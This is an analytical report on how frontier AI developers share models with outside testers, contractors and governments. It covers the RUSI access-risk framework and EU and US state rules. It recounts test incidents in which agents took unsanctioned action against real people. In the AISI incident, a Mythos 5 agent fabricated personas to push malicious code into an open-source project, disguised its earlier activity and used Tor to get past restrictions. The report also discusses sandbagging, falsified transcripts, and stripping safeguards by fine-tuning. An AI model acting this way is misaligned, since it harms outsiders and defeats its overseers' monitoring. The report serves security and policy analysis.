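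Anthropic responded to the confusion by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes and how easily people could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. Officials would find the scale useful only if they trusted the scores, so someone other than the model's developer would have to assign them.

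### Nationality and sudden loss of access

Before June, Anthropic chose Glasswing partners mainly by how important their software was and whether they met its security requirements. The order added citizenship as a criterion. Developers and their customers may now need controls that check the nationality of AI users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. This would be hard for a bank with engineers in ten countries, and harder for a developer whose contractors recruit thousands of workers. Nationality checks would also do little to prevent the incidents described earlier. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April had a stolen key, which would have worked regardless of their nationality.

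The exemption of 26 June was more practical because it approved an organisation together with its foreign staff. But Anthropic could initially restore access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Glasswing partners abroad had to wait for further talks with the government.

Partners also learned that they could lose a model on a Friday evening without warning. A company halfway through a search for flaws would have had to finish with an older model or wait. Access to Anthropic's other models continued, so the loss was manageable. Such a loss would be more serious for a hospital or power company that relied on one model for its daily defence. Such a partner should keep a second model ready, ideally from another developer.

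### OpenAI's restricted launch

By 25 June, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied when it launched the model on 26 June, and told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". The government gave the company permission for a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

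The executive order rules out reading its framework as a mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary only in name, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June. The White House's denial that the framework is a licence accurately describes the order. But the arrangement worked like a licence in practice when OpenAI delayed a finished product at the government's request and released it widely after the government agreed.

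A system like this could reduce supply-chain risk if officials know of dangers that a developer doesn't, for instance that foreign spies have infiltrated a proposed partner. Officials could also use it to reward political allies. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that gives one political party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because the partner list is secret.

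### Britain loses its place in the queue

In September, the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

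Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. It said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Both facts fit the official's account if American testers had finished with Astra in time, but neither government has published the dates of its tests.

The request kept a powerful model away from one more outsider, but that outsider, AISI, was one of the few testers able to find dangerous behaviour before customers did. AISI has a bigger budget than its American counterpart and finds problems that developers have missed, as its July tests showed.

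The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that Washington dropped the request in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that AISI could test the latest models but cautious about how long this would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

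### AISI's own incident

The July tests had also given the US government a reason to worry about where American companies' models went. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model practises hacking, and ran seven models on them for 122 runs in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what followed.

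In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Irregular reported break-ins in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, while about 1 in 12 of AISI's runs went wrong. These numbers measure different things, since most of AISI's cases were failed attempts, but the difference is large enough to suggest that an open connection combined with a very hard task is much more dangerous than a connection the model has to discover.

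Most of the actions were part of a long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

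A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the malicious code. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had used an ordinary connection, the general monitoring might have taken longer to detect it, because AISI had no tools designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

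AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own design. The prompt listed some systems as off limits but did not tell agents what they must not do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within scope. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so better prompts would not have prevented every case.

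The fault at Irregular was an accident, but AISI chose to have an open connection because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. However, it caught the problem itself within three days, whereas Irregular's lasted for months, and it had published an account by 5 August. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable.

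### Are governments the safest holders?

Governments have some advantages over every other outsider. They can give testers security clearances and prosecute those who leak. Their classified knowledge of weapons makes them irreplaceable for some tests. They also don't sell rival models, unlike Amazon or Google. RAND thought protecting model weights against a leading state's top-priority operations would probably require help from national security agencies, which suggests those agencies are better at this than laboratories.

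The same agencies are among the most valuable targets for foreign spies, and they have lost dangerous software before. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. A government tester that works with all the main laboratories may have several of their best models at once, with safeguards reduced, so a spy could steal them by breaking into one office instead of several companies.

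Both arguments treat "government" as a single holder, but a developer can infer little from the NSA's security about security at a $10 million civilian office without a permanent director. AISI's incident is also limited evidence about theft, because no outsider obtained a model and the agents did not attack AISI's own systems. It does show that a well-funded government institute can misjudge what a model will do, so official status is no reason to exempt a tester from the conditions Anthropic set for companies in August.

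The form of access matters more than who has it. For ordinary tests, an agency needs only an API key. A classified network is cut off from the internet, so a tester there can't reach the developer's usual API, and someone has to install a copy of the model inside the network. This is the riskiest kind of sharing, though the most secure test site may require it. If the government needs such a copy, one agency should host it for all the others, which would leave fewer sets of weights to guard than if the NSA, CISA and CAISI each kept their own. The developer would still have to trust the host to use the model only for testing, and an agency like the NSA could also use a model with hacking skills for other purposes.

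## The RUSI framework for secure third-party access

In May 2026 RUSI published a framework for deciding how much access to a model outside testers should get and how to secure it. Hurel and colleagues list the kinds of access testers ask for, rate the security risks of each and suggest precautions. They wanted to keep developers' fear of leaks from denying testers the access they need to test properly.

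### The case for deeper access

A tester who can only send prompts and read answers can prove that a model has a flaw by finding a prompt that triggers it, but can't prove that no such prompt exists, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. For this reason, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such black-box tests are unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors.

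Testers who can see inside the model have to guess less. Gradients, for example, show how small changes to an input would change the output, so a program can use them to improve an attack step by step. Internal access can also provide evidence that a flaw is absent. To test whether a model panders to users by agreeing with their politics, a black-box tester can only compare its answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. A white-box tester can also train a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally and so can't adjust its answers to them.

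Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. A tester who can fine-tune a model therefore learns what a thief could get it to do.

Fine-tuning also helps detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to detect them. The models could underperform without leaving any sign in their answers or written reasoning, so black-box methods could miss them. Fine-tuning was the most effective detection method the second team tried, but it also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging by similar amounts. A tester who sees a jump in the score therefore knows that the model can do more than it showed, but not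 whether it was hiding the ability. A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what it can do more than whether it was hiding it.

Experts at a RUSI event on 12 May thought testing through an API was no longer enough for advanced models, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. One reason was that models now sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. The experts thought testers might need the model's raw chain of thought and internal representations to get realistic results.

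### The case for restriction

Developers don't want to lose expensive research, and they can't recall a model once somebody has copied it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that one bad access decision, wherever it is made, can create a global risk that lasts indefinitely. They also say that too little access does harm, because it delays safety research and concentrates power. When they wrote, there was little evidence on the size of either harm.

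A tester can learn valuable secrets without having the weights. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) favour wider access but acknowledge that sensitive information could leak from a tester, such as the examples used to remove a model's safeguards or a list of weaknesses in its filters.

Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its design, as Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed in 2024. At each step, a language model computes a list of numbers called its hidden state, *h*, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, *W*, to get a score for every word it could write next:

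scores = *W* × *h*

If the vocabulary has 100,000 words and the hidden state has 4,000 numbers, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. Someone who collects the full scores for slightly more than 4,000 prompts can count those ways with standard linear algebra. This count is the length of the hidden state, a good clue to the model's size.

Black-box testing avoids many of these risks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and adds that its results reflect how a system would behave in practice. A tester who has fine-tuned a model is no longer testing the version customers will use. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

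They also suspect that developers have less respectable reasons for withholding deeper access, since it could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. They reply to concerns about leaks that an outsider can run many white-box methods through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can work on the developer's premises. They think an auditor under such precautions need be no riskier than an employee, and is perhaps less risky, because rivals regularly try to hire a developer's researchers. They admit that designing such an API is an unsolved problem, because some combinations of internal data would let a tester reconstruct the weights.

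The strongest argument for restricting access concerns copies of the weights, which most deep tests don't require. OpenAI, for example, has let ordinary customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API without giving them the weights. Vetted testers are less of a risk than anonymous customers, though an unreleased model is more sensitive than GPT-3.5. The sensible aim is "minimal sufficient access", a term from *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023). To apply this, a developer has to know which risks each kind of access carries.

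### How RUSI produced the framework

RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025. In the first, participants discussed how to think about the risks of outside testing. In the second, they matched those risks to types of access, and in the third they looked for ways to reduce the risks. They included AI engineers, professional testers and security specialists from laboratories, government and civil society. Including people consulted individually, 39 experts contributed. Workshop participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in January and February 2026.

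Google's support for the project does not seem to have biased the result in favour of developers. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical testing, and the framework makes developers responsible for every technical precaution.

Like RUSI's framework, the matrix in the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* relates access to risk. It covers the risks that a model poses to individuals and society as access to it widens. Hurel and colleagues ask more narrowly what could go wrong when a developer gives a particular tester access.

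### Seven risks and one outcome

The framework sorts the dangers into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone changes the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards.
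- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive information by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker uses a tester's stolen key or login.
- **Access persistence:** a tester's access stays open after the agreed period, and someone exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues add weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. A jailbreak affects only the session in which it happens, whereas manipulation changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

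The RUSI paper illustrates its categories with examples from the wider industry, and some fit poorly. Its example of model manipulation is WormGPT, a criminal chatbot that somebody built from a model anyone could download, so nobody had abused a tester's access. Its example of access persistence is the Surge AI document that was open to anyone with the link, which is a clearer case of accidental exposure. The paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and that developers disclose few incidents. The categories are therefore based more on general experience in computer security than on known failures of AI testing.

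Hurel and colleagues also distinguish deliberate attacks, accidents and misbehaviour by the model itself. They concentrate on attacks and accidents, and only on what people do to cause them.

### Where the access levels come from

The framework describes depth of access using three levels, AL1 to AL3, which Charnock and colleagues proposed in January 2026. The levels combine what the tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester, and how much time the tester has. Each level includes everything in the level below.

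| Level | What the tester can do | What the developer shares | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts, also to versions without safeguards; read the chain of thought | System prompt, subjects covered in safety training, list of safety measures | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune on the tester's own data; see word probabilities and the filters' responses | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
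| AL3, white-box | See and change the network's internal activity; use gradients; fine-tune with a custom objective | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update and AL2 a model with a large jump in ability. They would consider AL3 when a release decision depends on the test. They derived the levels partly from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Some tests were too short to meet even the lowest level. Apollo Research and Britain's AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As far as Charnock and colleagues knew, no outside tester had used white-box access to test a closed frontier model.

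RUSI's version of the levels leaves out time, which is a weakness because time affects both the quality of a test and its security. Irregular's short deadlines left little time for checks, but when a tester has access for a month, a thief who steals the tester's key could use it for up to a month.

Researchers also disagree on what the names of the levels mean. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, together with source code and documentation. A contract for "grey-box access" could therefore mean different things to the two companies signing it. Hurel and colleagues rightly want everyone to adopt the same terms, but until then a contract should list each permission separately.

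### The Access–Risk Matrix

The matrix has a row for each type of access and a column for each risk, plus one for weaponisation. The summary of the RUSI paper mentions six types of access and its text seven, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. These five rows show the range:

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
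|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Environment and scaffolding | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

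"Scaffolding" is the software that gives a model tools, such as the ability to run code or use a network. A dash means the paper rates the risk as not applicable.

The ratings measure how much a type of access contributes to a threat. High means the access is the main mechanism and the attack would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps substantially but is not the main mechanism, and Low means its contribution is indirect or limited. Sending prompts is rated High for safety bypass because a jailbreak is a prompt. Access to computing infrastructure is rated High for persistence because intruders there are the hardest to detect and remove.

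A High rating therefore doesn't mean that an attack is likely or that it would do much damage. A developer who wants to compare two risks needs an estimate of both:

expected loss = chance of the attack × damage if it succeeds

The matrix gives neither number. It rates credential compromise only Medium for a tester who sends prompts, yet the theft of METR's key, which gave that kind of access, was expensive. The ratings are more useful for making sure no risk is overlooked than for deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

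Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access overall, and that queries and evaluation data are the least risky. A rough score that counts High as three points, Medium as two and Low as one supports the first conclusion but not the second. Changing the internals scores highest, at 18. Queries score 13 and evaluation data 11, but configuration (settings such as the system prompt) scores 9 and the test environment only 5. With the other values unchanged, the environment stays last as long as a High is worth less than seven points. Either the environment is the safest thing to share with a tester, or its row is missing some ratings.

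### An example: grey-box access with fine-tuning

Suppose a nonprofit wants to test whether an unreleased model could help someone attack a power grid. It asks to fine-tune the model on 500 of its own examples, see word probabilities and read the developer's test results. This is AL2 access, and it covers three rows of the matrix: queries, changes to the model's internals, and evaluation data. Hurel and colleagues give no rule for combining rows. The cautious choice is to take the highest rating in each column, which gives a High rating in five of the eight columns.

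The next step is to choose precautions from the framework's list. The framework makes the developer responsible for all technical controls. The developer and the tester share responsibility for contractual controls and, with one exception here, for procedural ones.

| Risk | Rating | Technical control (developer) | Procedural control (shared) | Contractual control (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
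| Theft | Medium | Environment that blocks exports | Logging and review of sessions | Duty to destroy data afterwards |
| Reconstruction | Medium | API limited to the agreed test | Review of query patterns (developer alone) | Ban on collecting answers for distillation |
| Manipulation | High | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Safety bypass | High | Sandboxed fine-tuning | Time limit on access | Agreement on how to disclose flaws |
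| Weaponisation | High | Access that depends on clearance or scope | Vetting of the tester | Deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | High | Tools that block data leaks | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Hardware security keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access begins |
| Access persistence | High | Automatic expiry of keys | Checklist for ending access | End date in the contract |

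The developer would make a separate copy of the model on its own servers. Each named researcher at the nonprofit would get a hardware-bound key that worked only for that copy and expired on an agreed date. The nonprofit would upload its 500 examples, the developer's system would fine-tune the copy on them, and the researchers would send prompts to the fine-tuned copy. At the end, the developer would delete the copy and confirm that every key had stopped working.

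The separate copy also helps with model manipulation, for which the framework lists no controls. The risk is High because someone who can change a model could plant a backdoor in it. But customers never use the nonprofit's copy, so a backdoor in that copy would not reach them.

Safety bypass is harder to contain. If the fine-tuning works, the developer's servers will hold a model that would help attack a power grid, and anyone with a valid key can use it. The most dangerous period begins when the test succeeds, so the developer should delete the copy as soon as the nonprofit has its results, even if several days of the agreed access remain.

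"Shared" responsibility also needs dividing up, or each side may assume the other is doing the work. In monitoring, for example, the developer sees all the traffic but doesn't know which requests are genuine, while the nonprofit knows what it is running but may not be watching the total traffic. Heavy normal use can hide a theft, as it did at METR. The nonprofit could sensibly send the developer a schedule of its tests, and the developer could raise the alarm about anything outside it.

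Some of the controls conflict with good testing. If the nonprofit destroys its transcripts when the contract ends, nobody can review them if a fault is found later, the way Anthropic reviewed its own records in July. The developer could keep an encrypted archive that the nonprofit has the right to consult.

Charnock and colleagues would find the five High ratings excessive, since they think AL2 is "unlikely to pose significant security risks" and that developers could offer it now. The disagreement arises largely because the matrix puts fine-tuning through an API in the same row as editing the weights directly. Charnock and colleagues are more convincing on theft and manipulation, because the weights never leave the developer and no customer uses the altered copy. But Hurel and colleagues are right to rate safety bypass as High when the model has strong hacking skills, because fine-tuning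 is an effective way to remove its refusals.

### The framework and the incidents of 2026

RUSI thanks Omer Nevo, a co-founder of Irregular, among the experts who contributed. The first known break-in from Irregular's tests happened in January 2026, while experts were reviewing drafts of the framework, and nobody had noticed it when RUSI published in May. The incidents came to light two months later. They began in the environment and scaffolding, the part of a test that the matrix treats as safest.

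That row has only two ratings, for safety bypass and access persistence. The lack of a rating for credential compromise looks like an oversight, because another table in the same paper links that risk to the environment and counts API keys as part of it. METR lost its key through this route in March. A reader of the matrix could still find the risk of stolen keys under queries, but might not think to check the server the agents run on.

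The matrix also has gaps for accidental exposure and weaponisation, but Irregular's open internet connection fits neither category. Hurel and colleagues define accidental exposure as revealing information about the model, and Irregular revealed none. Weaponisation requires an adversary, and there wasn't one. Filling in the two cells would therefore not be enough, and the matrix needs another column for harm that a model does to outsiders during a test.

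The column is missing because the RUSI framework explicitly excludes model misbehaviour. A project on information security has to limit its scope, but this choice left out the risk that did the most visible damage to outsiders that summer. The framework is mainly designed to protect a developer's model, not the people whom the model put at risk in Irregular's tests.

The list of controls has a similar gap, since none of them requires anyone to check that a test environment is offline or to tell the model which targets it may attack. Anthropic added both requirements to its own conditions in August. The security assessment that Hurel and colleagues recommend before access begins might have caught the open connection, if the assessor had looked for one. Assigning all the technical controls to developers also doesn't match how outside testing works. Irregular ran its own sandbox and METR ran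 its own server, so only they could have fixed the settings that failed.

None of these incidents required deep access to a model. Irregular's hacking tests needed only AL1, which already includes versions of a model with the safeguards off, and METR's thief had an ordinary key to public models. The access levels are a good guide to how much a tester can learn, but they don't reliably indicate how much harm a test can do. To judge the potential harm, a developer also needs to know what the model is capable of, which safeguards are off and what the test machines can connect to.

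The framework covers only outside testers, not the data contractors who reached Mythos Preview, but its controls would still have helped. One of them, least privilege, gives people access only to what they need for their task, which would have meant a separate permission for each model. The training-data row, with High ratings for capability reconstruction and accidental exposure, also fits the breach at Mercor well. A developer could apply both to its contractors as written.

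The framework's matrix fits cloud hosts less well. It rates computing infrastructure as Medium risk for theft, which is reasonable for a tester with limited access to a server. But if a host has the weights on its own machines, its access would be the main mechanism of any theft by its staff, which meets the framework's definition of High risk.

The framework also leaves out government regulators. In a June commentary for RUSI, Hurel applied the framework's principles to the US executive order that offers officials up to 30 days with a model before anyone else. Hurel asked whether 30 days was the minimum a security review needs or just the number that could be negotiated, whether officials could use the model only to assess the ability in question, and whether the developer could withdraw access. The order leaves all three questions open, though a developer would put them to any other tester.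 Hurel also wrote that "trusted partner" and "preview access" are political labels that do not specify what anyone may do with a model.

Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative. They based them on research, public incidents and the judgement of the workshop members, and do not explain how the group settled disagreements. They want to revise the matrix as evidence from real tests accumulates. That evidence will be uneven, because Anthropic has published far more about its incidents than Google or Meta. A revision that only counted disclosed incidents would make the most open developers and testers look the least safe. To avoid this, RUSI would need all of them to report on the same terms, including on tests in which nothing went wrong.

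## What the law and proposed audits ask about outside parties

RUSI's framework is voluntary, but Europe, California and New York have passed binding laws, and researchers have proposed audits to check what companies actually do. Most of these rules cover unreleased weights, even when they are stored on another company's machines. They are much weaker on outsiders who use a model without holding its weights, like the contractors who accessed Mythos Preview or the testers at Irregular.

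### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the practical detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

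Signatories promise to protect their models "along the entire model lifecycle", and some of the measures apply specifically to unreleased weights. A developer must keep a secure register of every device and location that stores them. It must encrypt them in storage and in transit, set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and limit physical access to data centres to people who need it. It should also use confidential computing "as appropriate". These duties still apply when the developer rents the machines from Amazon or Google. A developer may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

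The Code is also relevant to the disagreement between Habryka and Karnofsky over whether a cloud host's staff are insiders. It describes the typical outside attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This is close to RAND's level 3, except that the attackers have no existing access to the target. A host's technician already has some access. The Code defines insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI models "with access to sensitive organisational resources", which fits the technician regardless of employer. Its examples are mostly a company's own managers, researchers and employees, so a developer could still argue that a host's staff are not insiders.

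One measure requires signatories to run background checks on "employees and contractors" who have, or might reasonably get, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. Anthropic's 50,000 feedback workers had neither kind of access, because they only sent prompts and read answers. Under another measure, only people the developer has explicitly authorised may have "interface-access" to unreleased weights, with a check at least every six months. That phrase seems to have been written for engineers who work on the model directly, but a regulator could perhaps interpret it broadly enough to cover API requests, in which case the measure would have applied to the April outsiders.

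Signatories must also check training data for signs of tampering, which covers data that suppliers provide.

All these security duties lapse once anyone can download a model more capable than the developer's own. This is reasonable, because a thief could then get the better model for free, but the protection may not last long. If GLM 5.3 really was as capable as Mythos 5 by August, the older Mythos Preview may have lost its protection within months of its announcement.

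### What the Code requires of testers

Signatories to the Code must normally have independent external evaluators assess a new model. To qualify, an evaluator needs "appropriate internal and external information security protocols", and the developer must take suitable security measures when it gives testers deeper access. These requirements are the closest the Code comes to making a developer responsible for another organisation's security. However, the developer chooses the evaluator, and the Code does not define which protocols are appropriate.

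The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, far longer than Irregular usually had.

The Code also requires sandboxes around models, but their stated purpose is to stop a model from copying out its own weights, which no model did at Irregular. A sandbox could meet this requirement and still let a model attack a stranger's website. A developer would then have to rely on its general duty to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, which is much vaguer than an instruction to close the sandbox's internet connection.

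After release, signatories to the Code must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. The Code therefore increases the number of outsiders with access to a powerful, unfiltered model, and lets developers choose how to secure each outsider's access.

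### Five days to report

A signatory has five days to tell the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, after learning that its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of weights. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The break-ins from Irregular's tests look like a fairly clear case, because the models carried out the attacks. The April access to Mythos Preview is less clear. The outsiders took no weights and are not known to have attacked anyone, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

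Anthropic publicly disclosed its first three incidents about six days after finding them. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies had informed them of their incidents before going public. Anthropic therefore either met the five-day limit for those three incidents or narrowly missed it.

The five-day limit did not speed up the discovery, because it starts only when the developer finds out, and Anthropic did not learn of the January break-in until August. The Code sets no deadline for a tester or host to warn the developer. It only requires signatories to tell third parties how to report an incident. A developer that wants to know sooner has to put a deadline in the contract, and it should be short, given that Fireworks took nine days to contact Notion.

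### Do the European rules cover a test?

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, just after the first disclosures. On 9 October its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the incidents with the Commission's panel of scientific experts. The AI Office then sent Anthropic and OpenAI questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

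Some lawyers think the Act does not apply. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and most of the models at Irregular were probably still unreleased. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but nobody at Irregular or Anthropic meant to test in the real world.

A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the Act during testing. The Act does apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. This reading protects the victims of an escape, but it makes a developer's liability depend on luck. If two companies left the same connection open, the Act would apply only to the one whose model happened to find a target that mattered in Europe. Requiring a closed sandbox before the test begins would be more useful, but the official's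 reading appears to rule that out.

The Commission has a better argument where the model was already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents' messages run until 13 July, five days after OpenAI got permission to release GPT-5.6 widely. If European customers could use the model by then, OpenAI can hardly describe it as a pure research project. The Code also requires signatories to update their risk assessment of a model on the market after a serious incident or near miss. The Commission could therefore examine whether the companies did so for the models they later released, without deciding whether the original test was exempt. It probably still could not act on Anthropic's internal research model.

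On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though the decision could be delayed until January. People who described the plan said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The article does not mention Google or Meta, although models from both broke into companies during Irregular's tests.

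### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US state law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights from unauthorised "modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

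That wording covers a thief at a cloud host as well as one on the developer's staff. It does not cover someone who runs a model with a stolen key, because that person neither modifies nor transfers the weights. The state also sets no minimum standard, so a developer with weak protection complies if it describes that protection honestly and keeps to the description.

The framework must also describe the company's use of third parties to assess risks, according to DLA Piper (2025). The law does not require those third parties to be secure. Its definition of "deploy" also excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a developer does not have to publish a transparency report when it gives an unreleased model to a data contractor or tester. Glasswing was different because its partners used Mythos Preview for their own work. SB 53 does cover internal use, requiring large developers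 to manage the catastrophic risks it creates and send the state regular summaries of their assessments.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, and none of the incidents of 2026 is known to have injured anyone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The ExploitGym agents that falsified their transcripts may come closest to meeting the definition.

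New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, a shorter deadline than California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not cover anything described so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the two state laws together and rates both as fully including information security, as it does the EU Code. The rating shows only that they cover the subject. The Code lists measures such as encryption and background checks, whereas California lets the company choose its measures.

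### Can a contractor's worker raise the alarm?

Anthropic learned of the April access from an outside tip, so it matters whether people at suppliers can report a problem safely.

California's new whistleblower protection is for employees, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) analysis. The final law's main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover a freelancer who rates answers through Mercor or an engineer at Irregular who notices that a sandbox is connected to the internet. New York's general whistleblower law, which is separate from the RAISE Act, has covered individual independent contractors since 2022 and may help some of these workers.

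The EU goes further. Under the Code, a healthy company does not retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information from work done for the developer. That wording covers a supplier's workers, but it is an example of good practice and not a firm promise. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to reports under the AI Act, is stronger because it expressly covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The directive is unlikely to help a freelancer in Kenya or the Philippines, whose main fear is that the platform will stop sending work.

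### Ordinary checks on suppliers

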